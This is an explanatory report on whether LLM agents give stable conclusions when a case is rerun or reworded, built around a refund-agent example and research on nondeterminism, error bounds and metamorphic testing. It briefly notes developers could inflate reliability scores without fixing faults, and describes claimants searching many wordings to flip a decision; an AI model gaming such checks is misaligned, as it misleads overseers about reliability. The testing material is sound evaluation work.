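# Reliability of LLM agents in consequential decision support: why conclusions must hold steady when the input is reworded

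## What does it mean for an agent's conclusions to be stable?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue text, which it does piece by piece in reply to whatever a user types. Businesses, clinics and laboratories now build such models into agents, which are programs that can look things up, operate other software and take several steps before giving advice or acting. An agent's conclusions are stable when they stay the same under changes that should not affect them, such as running the agent again on the same case or rewording the case, although a stable conclusion can still be wrong.

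### Models, agents and scaffolds

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes how a model adds each token. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token continuations, so two runs that differ at a single token can go on to produce very different text.

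"Agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two prominent definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Here, an agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it take several steps, such as calling tools, before it gives a conclusion or acts. That program, called the scaffold, supplies the instructions, the tools, the memory and the rule for when to stop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word "harness" for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment (the files, websites and systems the agent can reach) as separate parts. Because all of these shape what the agent does, stability is a property of the whole system, and testing the model alone is not enough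 to show whether the agent's conclusions are stable.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. Under the shop's policy, customers get a full refund if they report a fault within 30 days of delivery and did not cause it. A customer ordered headphones on 14 April, received them on 2 May, and wrote on 21 May to say that they no longer charged. The correct conclusion is to approve the refund.

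Hydari and Iqbal, who also use a refund dispute as their running example, describe an agent's work as a loop. Each round starts from a state, which consists of the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the policy text, the available tools, and the contents of the order database. The model generates text from that state, and the scaffold extracts an action from the text, such as a request to look up the order. The shop's systems return an observation, here the delivery date, and the scaffold adds it to the state for the next round. After a few rounds, the agent issues or denies the refund.

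### From advice to action

The consequences of an agent's conclusion depend partly on who sees it before it takes effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sorts agents into five levels named after the user's role. An operator directs every action, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when something fails or carries high risk, and an observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea machines.

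The shop could have its agent draft a recommendation for a clerk, or let it pay out without review. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the same agent can be acceptable in one setting and not in the other. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person catches its mistakes, yet be unfit to act alone. But the clerk's review only partly remedies instability, because the clerk normally sees one answer from one run and can't tell from it whether a different phrasing would have produced the opposite answer.

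Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on where current use falls. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API, about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to refunds or medicine.

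In this report, "consequential decision support" means advice or action by an agent that affects someone's health, rights, money or safety, or what counts as a scientific finding. This ranges from helping a clerk with a draft to making a payment without human supervision.

### One case, three wordings

The customer with the broken headphones could have written any of these:

- "My headphones arrived on 2 May and stopped charging on 20 May. I'd like a refund."
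- "I want my money back. The headphones stopped charging on 20 May and they only came on 2 May!"
- "Refund request: headphones, delivered 2 May. No longer charging as of 20 May."

These are equivalent inputs, meaning that every correct conclusion about one is also correct about the others. de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, turn the idea into a definition. Let M be an agent, p a problem, and τ a change to the problem's wording such that any correct solution to p is also correct for the changed version τ(p), and the other way round. The agent has perfect semantic invariance with respect to τ if, for every problem p,

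M(p) ≡ M(τ(p))

The sign ≡ means "has the same meaning as", so the two replies need not match word for word. In their formulation, a solution includes the reasoning as well as the final answer. For the shop, only the decision and the amount have to match.

*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) approaches equivalence slightly differently, treating two queries as equivalent when both map to the same underlying structure of known values and dependencies. The paper names three kinds of change that preserve this structure: reordering the facts, adding irrelevant facts, and paraphrasing. The second message above reorders and paraphrases the facts. A customer who mentioned that the headphones were a birthday present would be adding an irrelevant fact.

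A rewording can easily break equivalence by accident. If the message becomes "they stopped charging after a fall", the customer may have caused the fault, and a different decision could be right. Equivalence also depends on the decision. The exclamation mark in the second message is irrelevant to the refund, but an agitated tone in a message to a doctor might be clinical information.

Anyone who tests for invariance therefore has to check the rewordings first. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model write paraphrases, then discarded those that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. That agreement is high, but roughly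 one pair in twelve is still open to dispute in the worst dataset, which matters when the effect under study is only a few percentage points.

### Repetition, rewording and being right

Repeat consistency is agreement between runs of the same agent on exactly the same input. As an example of inconsistency, Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two.

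An agent's conclusion must stay the same, but the steps that lead to it can often vary without harm. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared the steps that agents took across identical runs. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a mean score of 0.87) but varied more in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). Variation in the details showed no significant link to failure. Tool order was more informative, as agents were correct 90% of the time where it was steady and 61% where it was not. Whether the shop's agent finds the order by name or by number makes no difference, but skipping the lookup could.

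An agent can have repeat consistency without semantic invariance, or the reverse. If it approves the first message on every run and refuses the third on every run, it is perfectly consistent across repeats but not invariant at all. A second agent might approve 60% of the time whichever message it receives. The wording has no effect on it, yet customers with identical claims get different answers. Someone who ran this second agent once on each message might well see a change and blame the phrasing. Evaluators therefore need a noise floor, the amount of disagreement that appears when they run the agent again on identical input.

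Correctness is agreement with the right answer, and some definitions fold it into stability. Yao and colleagues, for instance, define "reasoning consistency" as giving answers that are both consistent and correct across versions of a problem. Keeping the two apart is more useful here, because all four combinations can occur:

| | Right on most runs | Wrong on most runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Approves the refund for every wording, every time | Refuses it for every wording, every time, because it counts the 30 days from the order date |
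| Unstable | Approves on nine runs in ten and refuses on the tenth | Refuses on most runs and approves now and then |

If an agent in the lower left cell is right nine times in ten, independently on each run, then two customers with the same claim receive different decisions with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, which is more often than an accuracy of 90% seems to imply.

Conclusions that are stable but wrong, the upper right cell, are also common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models factual questions, drew fifteen random samples for each wrong answer, and recorded a "self-consistent error" when all fifteen repeated the same mistake. Across open models of up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Althoubi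 (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with and without the mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on; for the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so this finding is not an argument against using it, but it does weaken the case for believing a conclusion because the agent keeps repeating it.

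Agreement among an agent's answers is some evidence that they are correct, but probably less than most users assume. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but hard tasks produce both inconsistency and errors, which inflates the link. On easy tasks alone, a Gemini model's accuracy was 16.5 percentage points higher when it behaved consistently, while a Claude model that was nearly always right showed no such advantage. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found the reverse pattern in medicine, where among models with similar benchmark scores, those that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. This pattern appeared only when different models were compared, so a doctor cannot use it to decide which of a given model's answers to distrust.

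### Why the same input can give different outputs

The most familiar cause of unstable conclusions is sampling. If the model gives "eligible" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and "ineligible" 0.1, a decoder that samples will write "ineligible" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the decoder favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Users cannot always change this setting. Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models do not let users set it, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7.

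An LLM's outputs vary even at temperature zero. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers round the numbers inside a model to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) returns 0.1. A model computes its scores from enormous numbers of such sums.

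Adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a model's calculations, which would be harmless if the order never changed. Horace He showed that it changes mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers had assumed the cause was parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but given exactly the same set of requests, the server's calculation gives exactly the same result. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an agent's decision about a customer's refund could in principle depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

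He measured the effect by giving a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. Both birthplaces are correct, so a difference in text does not always mean a difference in conclusion. It can lead to one, particularly when the model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into divergent chains of thought and affect accuracy. The number and version of the processors also had an effect.

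Running a model as an agent adds other sources of variation. Hydari and Iqbal list changes in what the scaffold retrieves or remembers, retries after a timeout, and tools that return different results because a database or web page has changed. Fixing the random seed does not control any of these.

Removing every one of them would not produce semantic invariance either. A deterministic agent gives the same reply to the same message, but the three refund messages are different sequences of tokens, and the model will treat them alike only if it has learned to.

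### Stability as a part of reliability

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this definition does not yet fit agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests it will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing.

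They propose a working substitute in four parts, drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is repeatable behaviour under identical conditions. Robustness is steady performance when conditions change, such as when a request is rephrased, a tool fails or a date format changes. Predictability is the agent's ability to signal when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns how much harm its failures cause. Not every use needs all four in full. For example, a brainstorming tool would be less useful if it produced the same ideas each time.

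Stability, as used here, falls under two categories of this scheme, with repeat consistency under consistency and semantic invariance under robustness. But semantic invariance is stricter than the Princeton measure of robustness to rephrasing, which compares overall success rates before and after. If a rewording turns ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right, the success rate stays the same even though twenty customers get different answers. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern in plain question answering across thirteen models. Paraphrasing typically shifted average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, while as many as 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. They turned sampling off to isolate the effect of wording, but given what He found about busy servers, some of those changes may still be noise that a second run of the original question would also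 have shown.

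## Why should unstable conclusions hold back deployment?

An organization that is deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds, diagnoses or bail applications will usually have a score showing how often the agent was right in a test. The argument for demanding evidence of stability as well has five premises:

1. A test result on one wording supports trust in other wordings only if the agent treats them alike.
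2. Where a case has one right answer, different answers to equivalent inputs prove that the agent makes errors.
3. A decision-maker owes people in the same position the same treatment.
4. Whoever chooses the wording can choose the conclusion.
5. When thousands of people depend on one agent, it repeats its quirks at scale.

The conclusion is that nobody should rely on an agent for consequential decisions until its conclusions have proved stable. The premises rest on different grounds, so a reader can reject one and keep the others. Premises 1 and 4 are too strong as stated, and premise 5 supports one kind of stability more than the other.

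### What a test on one wording can show

Standard benchmarks present each problem in one fixed form. As de Zarzà and colleagues point out, anyone who relies on the score assumes it carries over to other phrasings.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) suggests that a model can answer one version of a question reliably and still fail a similar one. The study tested 18 current models on 136 families of four simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Questions in a family share their logic but differ in details such as names, order or layout, and each model tried each question six times. A model that lacked some ability should fail several questions in the same family, but this was uncommon. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three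 correctly on all six attempts. A tester who used only one of those three would have recorded a perfect score. The evidence is indirect, because some changes of detail also changed the right answer, and because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that an agent's sensitivity to wording and to chance undermines the usual assumption that a single decision-maker with steady goals produces all its replies. They also argue that developers should measure how far this assumption holds before, during and after deployment.

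Still, premise 1 goes too far. Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent on 2,000 messages drawn at random from those its customers sent. Even if the agent responds erratically to wording, its share of correct decisions is a fair estimate of next month's share, provided customers keep writing in the same way. The estimate gives little assurance about any one customer, or about customers in a new country who write differently. So the premise applies fully to tests that use one standard wording, but much less to tests that sample wordings from real use.

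### How disagreement proves error

A reviewer can catch an agent in a mistake without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a chess engine that plays better than any human this way. If the engine gives a position a different value after the board is rotated in a way that doesn't affect the game, at least one value is wrong, even if no human can tell which.

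The same reasoning puts a number on an agent's errors. Take a set of cases that each have one right answer, and give the agent each case in two equivalent wordings, A and B. Let e_A and e_B be its error rates on the two wordings, and let d be the share of cases on which its two answers differ. Two different answers can't both be right, so every disagreement contains at least one error. Therefore

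e_A + e_B ≥ d

and, dividing by two,

average error rate ≥ d/2

Suppose the shop puts 1,000 refund claims to its agent in two wordings and gets different decisions on 200 of them, so that d = 20%. Without judging any of the claims itself, the shop knows that at least 200 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong, which makes the average error rate at least 10%. The shop can also use the bound to check a supplier's figures. If a supplier says its agent is right 95% of the time on each wording, the agent can give different decisions on at most 10% of claims, so a measured 20% means the supplier's figure is wrong.

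When only two answers are possible, such as approve and refuse, the bound becomes an exact equation. A lemma in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) can be rearranged to give

average error rate = d/2 + share of cases on which both answers are wrong

If the shop's agent also wrongly refuses both versions of 50 claims, its error rate is 10% + 5% = 15%. The equation applies to repeated runs too. The earlier agent is right on nine runs in ten and contradicts itself on 18% of pairs of runs. The equation gives it an error rate of 9% + 1% = 10%, where the 1% is the chance that both runs are wrong.

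Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, estimated error from how often two independently trained classifiers disagreed on unlabelled data. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, note that two neural networks can disagree at any rate from zero to twice their error rate, but found that in practice networks trained from different random seeds disagree about as often as they err. If rewordings followed that pattern, the shop's true error rate would be nearer 20% than 10%. But the pattern may not carry over, because one agent's readings of two wordings have much more in common than two separately trained networks do.

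More wordings can give a tighter bound. Suppose the shop uses m wordings of each claim, and let s be the share of the m answers to a claim that go to the commonest answer. The right answer can't be more common than the commonest one, so at least 1 − s of the answers are wrong. Averaged over all claims, this gives

average error rate ≥ 1 − (average of s)

With two wordings, s is 1 when the answers agree and 1/2 when they differ, so the bound is d/2 again. Suppose the shop tries five wordings of each of 1,000 claims. The agent's answers are unanimous on 700 claims, split four to one on 200, and split three to two on 100. The average of s is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.92, so at least 8% of the decisions are wrong. Comparing the same answers two at a time gives d = 14% and a weaker bound of 7%.

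All of this assumes that the paired wordings are equivalent. If a share q of the pairs are not equivalent, the agent may have been right to answer those differently, and the safe bound falls to (d − q)/2. In the worst of Faghih and colleagues' datasets, annotators disputed about 8% of the paraphrases. A share that large would cut the shop's bound from 10% to 6%.

The true error rate can be far higher than this lower bound, because an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time never disagrees with itself. Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that 60% of models' wrong answers to financial questions were highly consistent across altered versions of the question.

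Adding a second model does not fully solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers two models that each judge a true claim and a false claim that contradicts it. If both models accept both claims, both must have made an error, but if both accept only the false claim, their verdicts look exactly as they would if both had accepted only the true one.

### Unequal treatment and chosen wordings

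Premise 3 applies even where no single answer is right, for instance when a contract clause supports two readings. A tribunal that reads the clause one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday may not have made a mistake, but the party who lost on Tuesday has a reasonable complaint. How serious that complaint is depends on what the decision-maker owed that party. A shop that publishes a refund policy invites customers to rely on it, whereas a private investor choosing between start-ups has made no such commitment and seems to wrong no one by following a hunch.

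Chance is not always unfair either, since people accept lotteries for places at popular schools. The earlier agent that approved 60% of valid claims whatever the wording worked like a secret lottery with equal odds. It still wronged the 40% it refused, because the policy entitled them to a refund. The agent that always refused the terse message is worse. Its refusals fall on people who write tersely, perhaps because they are working in a second language, and asking again in the same style won't help them. Semantic invariance therefore matters more for fairness than repeat consistency does.

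The fourth premise is that people who look for a favourable wording can find one. If an agent wrongly approves a weak claim for one wording in twenty, a claimant who tries twenty wordings has a 64% chance of at least one approval, assuming the results are independent. A methodical search can do better than trying wordings at random. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most promising examples, to look for chess positions on which the engine contradicted itself. They found up to nine times as many as by random sampling.

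If a model's answer to a legal question changes with the wording, a lawyer could generate many rewordings and show the court only the answer that most helps their case. Rewordings are easy to produce in bulk. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a study in which Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five scenarios and found that models were unreliable across them.

People can also steer an agent without meaning to. Psychologists call it the "framing effect" when people choose differently because the same options are worded differently. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the same effect in language models that act as judges. A doctor who suspects an infection may ask about it in a way that makes "infection" the likely reply, then treat the reply as independent confirmation.

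Someone who controls the wording of an input can't always choose the agent's conclusion. In a clear case, there may be no natural wording that changes the answer, and a claimant who gets one attempt and has no copy of the agent to practise on can't test different wordings. The danger is greatest in borderline cases where someone with a stake in the outcome can try repeatedly.

### One agent in place of many decision-makers

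Different clerks have different quirks. One may distrust customers who use exclamation marks and another may distrust customers who sound too calm, so a customer whom one clerk refuses may succeed with another. If every shop replaces its clerks with the same agent, the total number of wrong refusals may fall, but every shop could wrongly refuse the same people.

This harm comes from persistent quirks. If an agent errs at random, a refused customer might be accepted on the next attempt. Premise 5 therefore supports semantic invariance, but it counts slightly against making every run agree, because an agent that is consistently wrong about a customer will refuse them on every attempt.

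Using several suppliers would help less than one might hope, because different models tended to fail on the same version of a question in Kelly and colleagues' test. When at least three models failed on some version of a question, the version with the most failures accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on random versions. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and there were hardly any failures on the other three.

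### Will better models solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from capability. The first is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, just as a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors for one group than for another. The error bound strengthens this objection because it limits disagreement to twice the error rate. An agent that errs on 1% of claims in each wording can contradict itself on at most 2% of them.

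They reply that the argument holds only if accuracy is perfect. Agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can behave very differently, with one failing on the same tasks every time and the other on a different set each time.

The best models have since come to answer nearly all simple questions correctly, but some unreliability remains. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' test got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family of four questions counted as solved only if the model answered each question correctly on all four attempts. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Its chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four attempts was 97.9%, and its chance of answering correctly all four times was 97.5%, so nearly all its failures were on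 questions that it got wrong every time. Checking only whether its answers repeated would therefore have revealed almost no problems.

Chess engines surpassed human players long ago, yet they can still evaluate equivalent positions differently. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 positions that could be rotated or mirrored without changing the game. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the engine's values for the original and transformed positions differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced various kinds of inconsistency by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

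Greater capability reduces instability, and may already have reduced it enough for many everyday uses. But a buyer can't know that without testing the agent on varied wordings.

### When variety is useful

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that consistency can conflict with what users want. They note that repetition is a fault in brainstorming, and that agents that try different routes to a solution may adapt better to obstacles, though they are harder to audit. Training can also suffer, since a model that always repeats its usual strategy will not discover a better one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that people should weight each part of reliability according to the use, and leave out the parts that conflict with its purpose. For example, software teams that run a coding agent automatically on every change expect the same input to give the same output.

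That answer works if variety and stability apply to different parts of a task, as they often do. A research agent may usefully propose different hypotheses on different runs, but its verdict on whether the data support a given hypothesis should not depend on how a colleague phrased the question. Variety and stability are harder to separate when the conclusion is a choice among good options, such as which experiment to run next. For these tasks, a fair test would check whether every recommendation is defensible rather than whether they all match.

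### Does only average accuracy matter?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic agents. One is right in 92% of cases but sometimes changes its answer when the input is reworded. The other is right in 88% and gives the same answer however the input is worded. If every error does the same harm, the harms simply add up, and the test reflects the wordings of real use, the first agent will harm four fewer patients in every hundred. None of the five premises refutes this. Under those conditions the hospital should choose the first agent, because it would be wrong to sacrifice those patients for consistency.

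Those conditions often don't hold, however. Some processes succeed only if every decision in a series is right, so small differences in accuracy per decision lead to larger differences in how often the whole process succeeds. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, but 29.4 points behind when all sixteen attempts at a family had to succeed. An average can also hide errors that fall heavily on one group, such as customers who write tersely.

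Averages are particularly misleading for amounts of money. In *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in human judgment, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a standard formula from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of judgments around their own average. If an agent values identical €100 claims at €80 half the time and €120 the other half, its bias is zero, but every customer gets the wrong amount.

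Whether anyone can catch the errors also matters, and researchers disagree about whether those errors should be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, because its users can correct the fault or avoid giving it those tasks. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong, which would make its errors easier to notice.

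Unstable errors are less dangerous than consistent ones for an organization that repeats its runs, but more dangerous for one that acts on a single answer. Suppose two refund agents are each right 90% of the time, and the shop runs each claim through its agent three times and sends any disagreement to a clerk. If the first agent errs at random, independently on each run, the clerk sees 27% of claims and only 0.1% get a wrong decision that nobody reviews. If the second is always wrong about the same 10% of claims, the clerk sees no claims and all of those errors go through, unless earlier tests with known answers have shown which claims to hold back.

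### Human experts are inconsistent too

The central claim of *Noise* is that professional judgments vary far more than the organizations relying on them realize. If so, demanding stability only from agents could keep a worse system in place. *Not ready for the bench* describes a similar argument by the lawyers Hoffman and Arbel, that models need only be "good enough" to make contract interpretation cheaper and more consistent than it is now.

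Moral philosophers have debated how inconsistent a judgment can be and still be justified. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) gathered experiments in which people judged moral dilemmas under different wordings or in different orders. Where the change had a significant effect, it determined about 20% of judgments on average. Expertise did not reliably protect against these effects. In one experiment, 38% of philosophers with doctorates in ethics judged an act and an omission morally equal when the act came first, compared with 17% when the omission came first. Demaree-Cotton accepts that inconsistency reveals error, but argues that 80% reliability is probably enough for a belief to be initially justified, subject to later correction.

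That defence is weaker than it looks when applied to agents. The 20% comes from comparing separate groups of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such comparisons alone can't accurately show how far framing changes judgments, partly because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out in the group totals. Real messages also differ in many ways at once. If five features of the wording each had an independent 20% chance of deciding the outcome, at least one would do so 67% of the time. Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility but leaves it open for lack of evidence. An agent's conclusion can also lead to an operation or a payment, which is harder to correct later than a belief.

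The objection does defeat any demand for perfect stability. An agent should be compared with the people or procedures it would replace. If its decisions vary less than theirs and are at least as accurate, premises 2 and 3 favour using it. Premises 4 and 5 still apply, because nobody can privately try 2,000 phrasings on a judge, and judges differ in their quirks. Courts and hospitals also use appeals and second opinions to deal with human inconsistency, and an agent that replaces the person without keeping these safeguards may leave people worse off even if its decisions vary less.

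### When the wording carries information

The last objection is that a patient's tone can be clinical information, so an agent that ignored wording would discard evidence. Some apparent instability may therefore be good judgment. Demaree-Cotton makes a related point about experiments that replace a stranger called "Jim" with "you" in a moral dilemma. Readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, so they may be right to judge the two versions differently.

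The definition of equivalent inputs already excludes such cases. But a supplier could abuse this exclusion by claiming after any failure that the wording was informative, so whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which features of a message may affect the decision. For the headphones, these are the delivery date, the date of the fault and its cause. Even if terse messages came slightly more often from dishonest customers, terseness would still not be a reason for refusal under the shop's policy.

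Some changes to the input should affect the conclusion, but only in the right direction. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an early model, sometimes became more willing to grant a suspect bail after they added a crime to the suspect's record. The added crime was relevant, but it could not be a reason for leniency. Tests like this can catch unreasonable sensitivity even when the two inputs are not equivalent.

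### Which uses require stability

The argument for holding back deployment is strongest where a rule entitles people to a particular outcome, the agent's answer takes effect without a real check, and interested parties can word and resubmit their own cases. Refunds, benefit claims and insurance decisions can all fit this description. An agent used for such decisions needs to reach stable conclusions, and how stable they must be depends on the stakes and the existing alternative.

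Stability alone is not enough for any use, since an agent that refuses every claim is perfectly stable. Rabanser and colleagues warn that organizations could use good reliability scores to justify deploying too early, and that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults. For example, training an agent only to agree with itself could make it repeat the same wrong answer every time, so that disagreement between its answers would no longer warn users of the error.

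The argument is weak for brainstorming and for drafts that a person will rework anyway. It has little bearing on tasks where the agent is judging the wording itself, such as marking an essay for style. It is also weak where each result can be checked reliably. An agent that finds a mathematical proof on one run in fifty is still useful if software can verify the proof, because the other forty-nine runs waste only time and computing power.

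## How is stability measured, and what do the numbers mean?

Evaluators measure stability by giving an agent the same case several times, in the same or different words, and comparing its conclusions. Scores can measure different things even though most are fractions between 0 and 1, so the same agent can get a perfect score on one measure and close to 0 on another.

### Testing without a known answer

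Programmers normally test software by comparing its output with the correct output. They can't do this when the correct output is unknown or too hard to work out. In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed checking instead whether a program's outputs on related inputs are related as they should be.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network the answer is hard to check, but the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns different distances, it has a bug, though it may still be wrong when they match. The test also requires that the relation hold for the case being tested, and Chen and colleagues point out that this one fails in networks with one-way links, such as a town with one-way streets.

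Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains how to apply the method to language models. For the refund agent, the steps are:

1. Choose a relation, such as "rewording a customer's message does not change the decision".
2. Take a message, called the source input.
3. Reword it to make the follow-up input.
4. Run the agent on both.
5. Compare the two decisions, and record a violation if they differ.

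The tester repeats steps 2 to 5 on many messages and reports the share of violations. The tester only has to write the relation once and can then use it to check any number of messages without anyone labelling the right answers.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research. These most often require the output to stay the same, but some require it to change. For example, adding a negation to a statement should reverse some conclusions, and replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make a review's sentiment stronger. Tests of semantic invariance use the relations that require the same output.

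### Choosing what to change

These are the usual changes, applied to the claim for the broken headphones:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The headphones I received on 2 May have not charged since 20 May. Please refund me." |
| Reordered facts | The customer gives the date of the fault before the date of delivery |
| Added detail | The customer mentions that the headphones were a birthday present |
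| Removed detail | The customer leaves out the greeting and the colour of the headphones |
| Changed setting | The claim appears as an exercise in a staff training course |
| Changed data format | The order database returns "2 May 2026" instead of "2026-05-02" |

The last change affects what the agent's tools return and leaves the user's message the same. Rabanser and colleagues also renamed database fields and switched times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock. They defined four strengths of rewording for messages, from simple synonyms to a "naturalistic" level with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In tests with a simulated customer, they told the simulator to keep using the new style in later messages, because otherwise only the opening request would have changed.

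Comparing different kinds of change requires accounting for how much text each one alters. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, measured this on a scale from 0 to 1. Paraphrases averaged 0.48 and formatting changes 0.08. If paraphrases changed the answer more often, it might be only because they altered more text, so Zhang and Guo also compared rewordings of similar size.

It also matters whose words the tester changes. Some studies reword the operator's instructions to the model and leave the cases alone. A shop can stick to one set of instructions, but it can't control how customers write.

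### Checking that the versions are equivalent

If a rewording changes the question, an agent that answers both versions correctly will look unstable. To reduce this risk, *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of models that grade other models' work, checks mechanically that both versions of an instruction ask for the same set of possible answers and that neither asks the reverse question. Zhang and Guo required reordered and reformatted questions to keep every number, unit and question word, and had a language model judge the paraphrases.

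Similarity scores are a weaker check of whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. "The fault appeared within 30 days" and "the fault appeared after 30 days" share nearly all their words but call for opposite refund decisions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between its prompts. It also includes a better test, in which three people judged whether each pair set the same task. Their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judges therefore mostly agreed with each other, but this figure doesn't give the share of pairs they accepted as equivalent.

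A model that checks paraphrases has to judge the texts independently. *JudgeSense* gives no weight to the unanimous verdict of its checking models, because they had consulted the program that generated the wordings. Faghih and colleagues tested their paraphrases by repeating their analysis with increasingly strict filters. If bad paraphrases had caused the instability, it should have shrunk as the filters tightened, but their conclusions held.

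Two versions of a question can have the same right answer but differ in difficulty. One question in the study by Rabanser and colleagues asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. If an agent fails the original but answers the easier version correctly, its answer has not changed because of phrasing alone.

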